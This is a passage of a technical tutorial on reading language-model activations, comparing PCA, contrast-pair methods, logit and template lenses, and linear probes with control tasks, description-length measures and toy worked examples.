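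The sum of J-lens vectors captures only a tenth of the variance because it is limited to a few vectors and can't use negative coefficients. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, and in the middle layers the J-lens vectors together span most of the residual stream, so they aren't confined to a small region set aside for words. With enough vectors and negative coefficients allowed, the same method could reconstruct activations almost completely. For example, a sum restricted to one of the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can capture 64% of the squared length of (3, 4), and a sum of both captures all of it. For (−3, 4), a sum of both still captures only 64%, because reaching −3 requires a negative coefficient.

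PCA's first 25 directions are the same for every activation, may have negative coordinates, and explain at least as much variance as any other fixed set of 25. The J-lens decomposition instead picks a new set of up to 25 vectors for each activation, so across many texts it uses far more than 25 directions. A PCA direction might be a combination of thousands of J-lens vectors. The 10% therefore doesn't show where word-related directions would rank among the principal components. Any massive activations in the data would also lower the percentage by inflating the total variance.

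Directions that account for little variance can still have a large effect on a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's vector into a part made of 16 J-lens vectors, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping one concept's J-lens part for another's put the new word among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size. This test favours the J-lens, whose vectors are defined by their effect on output words, but it shows that ranking directions by variance, as PCA does, can put the ones that control an answer far down the list.

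### PCA on contrasting prompts

To find a direction for one feature, researchers can remove most of the unrelated variance before running PCA. They write pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and run PCA on the differences. This is a common step in representation engineering, where researchers use directions for concepts such as honesty to read and steer models.

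Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied the idea to truth. They turned a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". Suppose the two activations are c + y + s·t and c + n − s·t. Here c is the content they share, y and n are the traces of the words "Yes" and "No", t is a direction for truth, and s is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. The difference is

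(y − n) + 2s·t.

The difference no longer contains the content the two statements share. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" statements. If half the correct answers are "Yes", this removes y − n from the differences and leaves 2s·t, which varies only along the truth direction. They then take the first PCA direction of the differences and classify each question by the sign of its coordinate along that direction.

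Averaged over five models and ten datasets, PCA on contrast pairs was 70.1% accurate. Burns and colleagues' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), reached 71.2%. CCS trains a probe without labels to give a statement and its negation probabilities that are confident and add up to one. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. PCA did nearly as well as CCS without these constraints on the probabilities, so most of the benefit seems to come from the contrast pairs.

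The method relies on human judgement because a person decides which property should differ between the two prompts in each pair and which should stay the same. The researchers also balanced the datasets between the two answers, which requires the labels. If 95% of the correct answers were "Yes", s would hardly vary, and the variance along t would fall to about a fifth of its balanced value. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so it doesn't show which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both options and kept the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to determine the sign, in principle, without labels.

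### When another feature is more prominent

The derivation above assumes that nothing except truth changes sign from one question to the next. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, broke that assumption on purpose. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. PCA on the differences then classified the reviews at chance (50%), but separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with high accuracy.

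Both prompts in a pair contain the same added word, so its contribution would cancel in the simple sum above. The result means that the effect of switching "positive" to "negative" depends on the word that follows. Subtracting the activations removes only what is the same in both, so a large interaction of this kind can remain as the main source of variance.

The next test used a more realistic distraction, adding to each prompt a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". PCA and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that the direction represents Alice's beliefs, since it might only reflect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, because PCA doesn't identify what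 the direction represents.

The distraction has to be strong. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't state her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers to the company questions, while PCA still gave mostly correct answers. But a plot of the first three components showed the activations grouped both by topic and by whether the text was about a company, so a different method could have picked up either grouping.

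PCA was also sensitive to ordinary changes in wording. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, it was much more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. A direction that represents the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction, and without labels there is no principled way to choose between the two prompts.

The review's sentiment was still present in the distorted activations. It appeared as a weaker grouping in the plot of the first three components, and probes trained with the labels worked well in all the experiments. In 2022 Burns had suggested that only a few features behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and pick the right one. That would have worked for "Banana" and "Shed", where a researcher could have checked a few components against some labelled reviews. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the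 list stays short, since training on internet text encourages a model to represent the beliefs of many groups and people. Picking the right feature also requires some examples with known answers, which are hardest to get for questions that people can't answer.

### A map that appears during a prompt

PCA provides stronger evidence when the pattern it shows is too specific to be an accident of the data. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words produced by walking at random between neighbouring squares. The prompt never described the grid. At intervals, they averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and ran PCA on the averages. As the sequence grew longer, the first two components came to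 show the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, PCA showed a ring.

The researchers knew the layout but did not give it to PCA. Averaging mattered because it removed the variation between occurrences of the same word, leaving only the differences between words. The grid was wider in the middle than at the edges, which Park and colleagues attribute to the walk visiting central squares more often.

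With the days of the week, the first two components showed the ordinary cycle from Monday to Sunday, whatever order the prompt used. The order from the prompt appeared in the third and fourth. An analyst who plotted only the first two would have concluded that the prompt had no effect, although with enough context the model followed the new order well. (Seven averages can vary in at most six directions, so these four components cover most of the available space.)

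To check the plots, Park and colleagues used a measure called Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. It is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. They prove that if the activations minimise this energy without collapsing onto too few dimensions, the first two PCA directions give the standard coordinates for drawing the graph on a page. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy at choosing valid next words began to climb quickly. Changing activations along the components also affected that accuracy.

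Park and colleagues suggest that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph and then uses them to predict the next step. A reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, gives a simpler explanation. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that follow the rule "if B came after A before, predict B when A appears again". Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours in the graph, so this rule produces valid steps without any map of the graph. Removing these heads substantially reduced the model's performance.

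An induction circuit could also produce the map as a by-product, because it needs a head that copies information from each word to the next position. Consecutive words in a random walk are neighbours, so this copying mixes neighbours' activations. Suppose ten words on a ring start with unrelated random activations, and we add to each the average of its two neighbours' activations. A pattern that rises and falls k times around the ring is multiplied by 1 + cos(36k°), which is 1.81 for one cycle, 1.31 for two, and less than 1 for more. Variance grows with the square of these factors, so the one-cycle pattern has almost twice the variance of the next. It therefore takes up the first two components, and plotting them shows the ring. This needs only one round of mixing, and no step has to represent the whole ring.

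Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, argue that both mechanisms operate. When they mixed walks from two graphs in one prompt, PCA showed both graphs at once, in perpendicular sets of components. They think copying recent steps alone would not easily explain this. Their causal tests are stronger evidence than the plots. Replacing late-layer activations with those from a prompt that used only one graph almost fully transferred the preference for that graph. Adding the difference between the two graphs' activations also shifted predictions in the expected direction, while control vectors of the same length, or built from shuffled labels, did not.

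Even when PCA shows a map in a model's activations, the model may not be able to use that map for other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the graph-tracing experiment and again found that activations came to match the graph as the context grew. However, the models often could not use these representations flexibly.

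## What trained probes add and how they mislead

With PCA, someone has to work out afterwards what each direction means, whereas a trained probe starts from a property that the researcher has chosen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the method to image networks. At each layer they fitted a separate classifier,

softmax(Wh + b),

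with one row of W per class, and left the network itself unchanged. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes got 99% of new photographs wrong at the input and 31% wrong after the last of 16 blocks. The error fell at almost every block in between.

Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so it can't add information about the input. Probe accuracy can still increase with depth because it measures how easily a linear map can extract a property. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. A page of digits can encode the photograph completely, but a person would recognize the lion only by looking at the photograph.

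### Properties without a token

A researcher can train a probe on labels other than the network's own classes, such as a text's tense, its author or whether it is true, whereas the logit lens can only score tokens.

Trained probes can detect properties that the J-lens misses. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for four properties, including verb tense and programming language, by subtracting average activations on texts without the property from those on texts with it. They then removed the part of each probe that 25 J-lens vectors could account for. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens's ranking.

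When the model was prompted to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens, but the output of the probe for Python code hardly changed. This may be partly because the probe had its J-lens component removed, which makes it insensitive to directions the lens reads.

### Three ways to fit the direction

For a yes-or-no label, logistic regression models the probability of "yes" as

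P(yes | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ),

and chooses the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled examples. Difference in means needs no optimisation. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the average activations of the two classes, it sets

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies this difference by an inverse covariance matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each class's mean, so it measures only variation within the classes. Its inverse gives less weight to directions along which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the label.

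Suppose true statements have an average activation of (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0). Another feature, unrelated to truth, moves activations along (1, 1) with a variance of 4 in each entry, and each entry also has independent noise with a variance of 1. Within each class, both entries then have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4. Difference in means gives (4, 0). LDA gives a multiple of (5, −4), which is nearly perpendicular to (1, 1), so the unrelated feature has little effect on the score. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, LDA classifies 93% of statements correctly and difference in means 81%. With enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA here, because the true log odds are linear in h with weights proportional to (5, −4).

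LDA needs a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples than entries. Researchers usually add a small constant to the estimate's diagonal to make it invertible.

### What an accuracy figure can be compared with

*Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), points out that a probe's accuracy, such as 87.8%, means little without a comparison. This matters because researchers often argue that a model represents a concept if a probe for that concept is accurate. Common baselines include always guessing the most frequent label, probing simpler word vectors, and probing a network with random weights. An upper bound, such as human accuracy or the accuracy of a model trained specifically for the task, shows how much higher the score could be.

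Probes can be accurate even on a baseline network with random weights. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error of 8% on the input and 2% on the activations of an untrained network. A probe that is 98% accurate may therefore reveal nothing that the network learned.

The more entries an activation has, the more examples a linear probe can fit regardless of their labels. With 4,096 entries and a bias term, a probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,097 examples, unless the activations all lie on one hyperplane. Even on new examples, a probe can do well by memorising the labels of words that also appear in the training set.

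### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this memorisation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. They also trained probes on a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary one fixed, random tag. If "cat" gets the adverb tag, every "cat" in the data counts as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe must identify each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

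| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear and non-linear probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger non-linear probe could learn nearly any tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorised random tags for most words. Making a probe smaller helped limit memorisation, but dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help with non-linear probes.

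Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it to predict the part of speech. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore not reflect how well it represents grammar.

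The control task rules out only one alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy, that the probe memorised words. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from high selectivity that the activations encode the property. Suppose the true statements in a dataset are all familiar and the false ones are all unfamiliar. A probe for familiarity would score perfectly on truth and poorly on random tags, so it would be highly selective without detecting truth.

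Critics have also questioned the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task simply memorises each word's tag, so the task is a poor imitation of a linguistic one. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to design a control task for properties of whole sentences.

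A probe's accuracy on a control task, where it learns random tags, depends on the activations as well as the probe. If the probe alone were responsible, it should learn the tags equally well from any activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, the same linear probe memorised less from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also disputes that only the probe can be responsible. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite.

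### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to achieve a probe's accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the shared probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to get it to him.

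In the online version, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where θᵢ are the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. A variational version instead charges for the weights directly, with a penalty for moving them away from a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand.

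Suppose Alice sends 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the first 100 at one bit each. If the pattern is simple, the probe might give every later label a probability of 0.9, so each would take about 0.15 bits and the total would be about 237 bits. If the probe needed 500 examples before it could do better than guessing, the total would be about 576 bits, even though it would end up equally accurate.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while the variational code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. On the word embeddings below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they took more kilobits to encode (267 against 163). Random tags also had longer codes than real tags across ten probe designs, although accuracy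 on the embeddings was higher for random tags in eight of them.

Description length reduces the need to find a suitably small probe by trial and error. But it measures how strongly activations are linked to labels, not what the labels stand for. If familiarity is easy to read from the activations and matches the truth labels, the code will be short.

### Labels that match something else

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought (its written step-by-step reasoning) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain than with later ones, so the paper had to deal with the possibility that a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain.

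The paper uses two control tasks. One gives all activations from the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use the fact that early positions succeed more often, so any advantage of a probe trained on the real labels must come from something else.

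The paper measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random successful activation above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA and 0.263 in Qwen, and all 50 showed some improvement. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but it doesn't rule out that they rely on other features that distinguish successful activations from failed ones at the same position.

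A confound can stay hidden until the probe is tested on new data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites earlier truth probes that failed on statements containing the word "not". Those probes may have learned something that correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether a statement sounded likely.

### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

To test that explanation, Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", along with versions containing "not". In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of the plain city statements correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model gave them. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that detects likely text should therefore do badly on the negated statements. Marks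 and Tegmark also built a dataset of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings, to check whether a probe trained only on likelihood could be mistaken for a truth probe.

They first located the relevant activations in LLaMA-2-13B with a causal test. The prompt listed a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards TRUE. Three groups had a large effect: those at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. In the last group, applying the model's output step gave tokens such as "true", so the logit lens could already read the answer there. For PCA and probing, they used activations at the statement's final full stop, where the model seems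 to summarise the statement.

PCA often separated true statements from false ones, but not always along the same direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark explain patterns like this by assuming that the model represents both truth and another feature, such as whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are.

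This could produce all three patterns. Suppose the direction for truth, t, and the direction for association, a, are perpendicular and equally long. True plain statements then lie at t + a and false ones at −t − a. With "not", true statements lie at t − a and false ones at −t + a. True and false statements therefore separate along t + a when plain and along t − a when negated, and these two directions are perpendicular. They would be nearly opposite if a were much longer than t, and nearly the same if t were much longer than a.

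A probe fitted only to the plain statements would point along t + a, the sum of the truth and association directions, and would give every negated statement a score of zero. If the training data contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the true ones average t and the false ones −t. The association terms cancel, so difference in means recovers the truth direction. More varied training data can therefore fix a probe when more data of the same kind would not.

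Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model would have a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so knowing whether earlier statements were true helps predict later ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false linearly. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained models. These results make a truth direction more plausible, but a particular probe can still have found something else.

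### Correlated features and interventions

Marks and Tegmark also found that difference in means was about as accurate as other probes, including on new datasets, but its directions had more effect on the model's output. By changing activations during a run, they made models treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

This fits the earlier distinction between reading and steering directions. In the two-entry example, the average false statement is (−2, 0) and the average true one is (2, 0), so turning the first into the second means adding the difference in means, (4, 0). Logistic regression would give a multiple of (5, −4). Adding that would also lower the second entry, although true and false statements don't differ there on average.

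CS 221M makes a similar point with an example about students. Those who pass a final exam tend to have higher grades and to hand in more assignments, and these two features are correlated. Logistic regression may give assignments a negative weight, which could be read to mean that a professor should raise students' grades and have them hand in less work. The difference in means is positive for both features, because students who pass have higher grades and hand in more assignments on average. Neither method shows whether handing in more assignments would help students pass, and finding out requires an experiment.

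Difference in means fails when another feature is unevenly distributed between the classes. If the true statements are longer on average, the direction includes length. Logistic regression can reduce that error if the data contains enough short true statements and long false ones. If every true statement is long and every false one is short, no method can use the labels to tell truth from length.

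A few unusual statements can change the direction logistic regression finds when a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, as one often can when the vectors have thousands of entries. Training then moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. LDA averages over all the examples, but its correction relies on the covariance of the training data. If a different feature varies in the new data, the correction may remove the wrong thing. Marks and Tegmark therefore use LDA only when the test data comes from the same distribution as the training data, and use the plain difference in means otherwise.

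A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, whichever method supplies the direction. One experiment described in Belinkov's review trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example and so couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

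### From many activations to one answer

A text has one activation per token, but a label such as "this review is positive" applies to the whole text. Researchers often use the last token's activation or the average over all tokens, and this choice can determine whether a probe succeeds. If only one of 100 activations holds the relevant information, averaging shrinks its contribution by a factor of 100, but shrinks independent noise by a factor of only about ten. Using the last token avoids this, but works only if the model has moved the information there. Even a shift of one token can matter. When Marks and Tegmark used activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the top PCA directions sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as "China", regardless of whether they were true.

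EleutherAI tested probes that learn where to look. Its attention probe gives each token i the weight

aᵢ = softmaxᵢ(q·hᵢ + m·i)

and computes the score

Σᵢ aᵢ(v·hᵢ).

Training sets the vectors q and v and the number m, which favours later or earlier tokens. If q and m are zero, the result is an ordinary average, and when m is very large, only the last token counts. A probe can use several such heads and add up their scores. The score is not linear in the activations, because the activations also determine the token weights.

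On activations from Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, averaging probes generally beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets but did worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging probes on the first collection, while those with a single head had mixed results. On the second, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe. Training can fail to find a better solution even when a more flexible probe can represent it. Changing the optimiser improved the averaging probes on most datasets.

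Attention weights can also reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut. On a dataset of short biographies, the attention probe focused on words related to gender. That makes sense if the label is the person's gender, but if the label is their occupation, the probe may be using gender to guess it.

### The template lens

The J-lens can't read "blackmail" from Sonnet 4.5 because the word isn't a single token. For such words, Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens, a set of probes used together, with one trained for each word. Gong and colleagues used it in their comparison to score phrases from a fixed list.

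They started with about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that lead naturally to w and stop just before it, without using w anywhere. With μ_w for the average activation at the end of those passages, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance over the passages for all words, the direction for w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

This is an LDA probe that separates contexts about to produce w from the rest. A small constant λ stabilises the inverse. To read an activation, a researcher takes its dot product with every t_w and ranks the words by the result. Each entry can be any number of tokens long.

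The J-lens measures how changing an activation changes the output, while the template lens measures which activations occur before a word. Gurnee and colleagues connect the two through Stein's lemma. If x is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a differentiable function, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

Let x be the activation, g(x) the probability that w comes next, and P(w) the overall probability of w. The left side is the average effect of small changes in x on g(x), which is close to what the J-lens measures. On the right, weighting each activation by g(x) gives an average over the occasions when w comes next, so the right side equals P(w)·Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ). This is the same as the template, apart from λ and a scale factor.

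The lemma assumes a normal distribution. If a single number x has mean 0 and variance 1, and g(x) = x³, the left side is the average of 3x², which is 3. The right side is the average of x⁴, which is also 3 if x is normally distributed, but only 1 if x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second case, the template would understate the effect by a factor of three. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the massive activations found in many models are an extreme case.

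The output also depends on activations at other positions, which later layers read through attention. Suppose an earlier token makes "photosynthesis" likely and also shifts the current activation slightly. The template includes that shift because it tends to come before the word, even if changing the current activation would have no effect. The J-lens would leave it out. The J-lens also differentiates the final activation instead of the word's probability, so it wouldn't match the template exactly even if the lemma's conditions held.

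The template lens handles long words much better than the J-lens. On a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". When a question required the unstated step "photosynthesis", the template lens ranked the whole word first and the J-lens showed only "phot". Across 126 prompts with unstated steps of one to four tokens, the template lens found the steps about equally often at every length. The J-lens performed similarly on single tokens but did much worse on longer steps.

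The templates also worked in causal tests. When asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

Like the tuned lens, however, the template lens sometimes shows the final word in early layers instead of the steps that lead to it. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to training both methods to predict what the model will output. A feature that reliably comes before an answer can get a large weight whether or not the model has computed the answer. Some words also rank near the top in many transcripts where they aren't relevant, so the researchers removed them from the list. Even when counting only words on the list, the template lens placed the model's next word in its top ten just 67% of the time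 at the final layer.

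## One set of activations read in three ways

The template lens and the J-lens can give different words for the same activation because they use different directions. The results of PCA, the logit lens and trained probes can differ even more, and activations with three entries are enough to show how.

### Eight activations

Suppose a model is about to name a city, either Paris or Rome, in a text that is either French or English. The first entry of its activation is 10 or −10, depending on something irrelevant such as the page layout. The second is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The third is 2 for French and −2 for English. The three properties are independent, and all eight combinations of signs are equally common in a balanced dataset. W_U has the row (0, 1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, −1, 0) for "Rome". The example omits normalisation to keep the arithmetic simple.

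Because the entries vary independently, the PCA directions are the three axes, and the variance along each axis is the square of its value. Page layout accounts for 95.2% of the variance, language for 3.8% and the city for 1.0%. PCA therefore ranks the city last, although it is the only one of the three properties that affects the output.

The logit lens reads only the second entry. When that entry is 1, "Paris" has a logit of 1 and "Rome" a logit of −1, so "Paris" gets a probability of 0.88. When it is −1, "Paris" gets 0.12. The lens always ranks the right city first, and its output is the same for French and English texts. Applying RMSNorm would lower the 0.88 to 0.58 because the first entry is large, but it would not change the order of the cities.

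A probe trained on language labels can use the direction (0, 0, 1) and classify every text correctly. A probe trained on city labels can use (0, 1, 0), the direction of the difference between the two rows of W_U, so it can distinguish the cities as well as the logit lens does.

Applying PCA before training a probe can lose information. Keeping only the first two PCA components, so the probe has fewer weights to fit, would retain 99% of the variance. A language probe trained on those two components would still be perfect, but a city probe would do no better than guessing.

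### A direction the logits barely register

In this example, language has no effect on any logit because W_U has only two rows, and both give the activation's third entry a weight of zero. A real W_U has far more rows than an activation has entries, so the full set of logits normally retains all the information in the normalised activation.

Suppose we add the French word "le" to the example as a third row of W_U, (0, 0, 0.1). Its logit is 0.2 in a French text and −0.2 in an English one. When the next city is Paris, the lens now gives "Paris" 63% in a French text and 70% in an English one, so its output depends weakly on the language direction. "Paris" is the top token either way, so someone reading only the top token would learn nothing about the language, but a probe on the logit for "le" would classify the language perfectly.

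### The same features on different axes

Now suppose that one layer earlier, language is on the second axis, with values of ±2, and the city is on the third, with values of ±1. The last layer swaps the two before W_U is applied.

The lens still reads the second entry when applied to the earlier layer. It gives "Paris" 0.98 for every French text and 0.02 for every English one, and it matches the city only half the time. These probabilities are closer to 0 and 1 than those at the last layer, where the lens is always right, because the values for language are larger than those for the city. A high probability can therefore come from a feature that has nothing to do with the tokens on the list.

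The choice of test prompts could hide the problem. If 80% of the French texts were about Paris and 80% of the English ones about Rome, the lens would appear to predict the city with 80% accuracy at this layer.

A city probe refitted at the earlier layer can use the weights (0, 0, 1) and recover the city every time. A city probe fitted at the last layer and applied to the earlier one without refitting would fail exactly as the lens does. Both fail because they use weights learned for the last layer, whether from pretraining or from a labelled dataset.

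Multiplying the activation by a matrix that swaps the two axes before W_U also solves the problem:

(x, y, z) → (x, z, y).

The lens then gives "Paris" 0.88 or 0.12, as at the last layer. A tuned lens could learn this matrix, and the J-lens would find it by differentiating the last layer. PCA's figures are the same at both layers because it finds its directions separately for each one. Its second component accounts for 3.8% of the variance and separates French from English at both.

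### A nuisance that agrees with the label

The last variation returns to the original axes but makes the dataset unbalanced. Page layout now has the same sign as language in 75% of cases, perhaps because most of the French texts came from one website. Sixteen activations are enough to represent this, with three copies of each combination in which the two signs agree and one copy of each in which they differ.

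The average French activation is (5, 0, 2) and the average English one is (−5, 0, −2), so the difference in means is (10, 0, 4). Its dot product with an activation is ±100 from page layout plus ±8 from language. The layout term always determines the sign, so this probe identifies the language correctly only 75% of the time. Logistic regression can learn the direction (0, 0, 1) and score 100%, because the training data includes exceptions to the usual pairing of layout and language.

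LDA also works here, with a small correction. Within each language, the first entry has a variance of 75 and the third has a variance of zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Adding 1 to its diagonal gives the direction (0.13, 0, 4). Page layout then contributes ±1.3 to the score, and language contributes ±8.

The failure can occur with much less than 75% agreement. If the signs agree in a fraction a of cases, the difference in means is (20(2a − 1), 0, 4), and page layout outweighs language when a exceeds 52%. A dataset with 53% agreement looks balanced, but the difference in means would classify only 53% of it correctly. A researcher has to balance an irrelevant feature more exactly when its variance is larger.

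PCA can help remove such a feature. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) tests this on directions for emotions. For each emotion, it subtracts the average of the other seven emotions' mean activations from that emotion's mean. It then fits PCA to 12,810 emotionally neutral texts and removes the leading components from the emotion direction. With U holding k of these components as columns, a direction d becomes

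d − UUᵀd.

In the toy example, the eight original activations can serve as the neutral texts. Removing one component turns (10, 0, 4) into (0, 0, 4), which classifies every text correctly. Removing two also deletes language, leaving a vector of zeros. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* likewise warns that removing what varies in neutral text may discard information relevant to sentiment, and it evaluates the original and cleaned directions separately.

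### When the methods find nearly the same direction

PCA, difference in means and logistic regression agree much more closely when the texts differ mainly in the feature of interest. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used short film reviews that all followed one template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it". They took GPT-2 small's first-layer activations at the adjective and looked for a direction that separates positive adjectives from negative ones. PCA used no labels, but the template had removed most of the other variation.

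They then tested the directions on other text. They scored tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, took the highest-scoring 0.1% and the lowest-scoring 0.1%, and used GPT-4 to classify each token as positive, neutral or negative in its context. They also wrote 27 examples with negated words, such as "Don't doubt it", and checked whether the negated word's score changed sign between the first and tenth layers.

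| Direction | Cosine similarity with difference in means | Accuracy on extreme web tokens | Negated words that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | 80% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | 89% | 100% |
| First PCA component | 0.946 | 81% | 78% |

A random direction had a cosine similarity of 0.005 with the difference in means, so the methods agree far more than chance would predict. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods find noisy approximations of a single sentiment direction.

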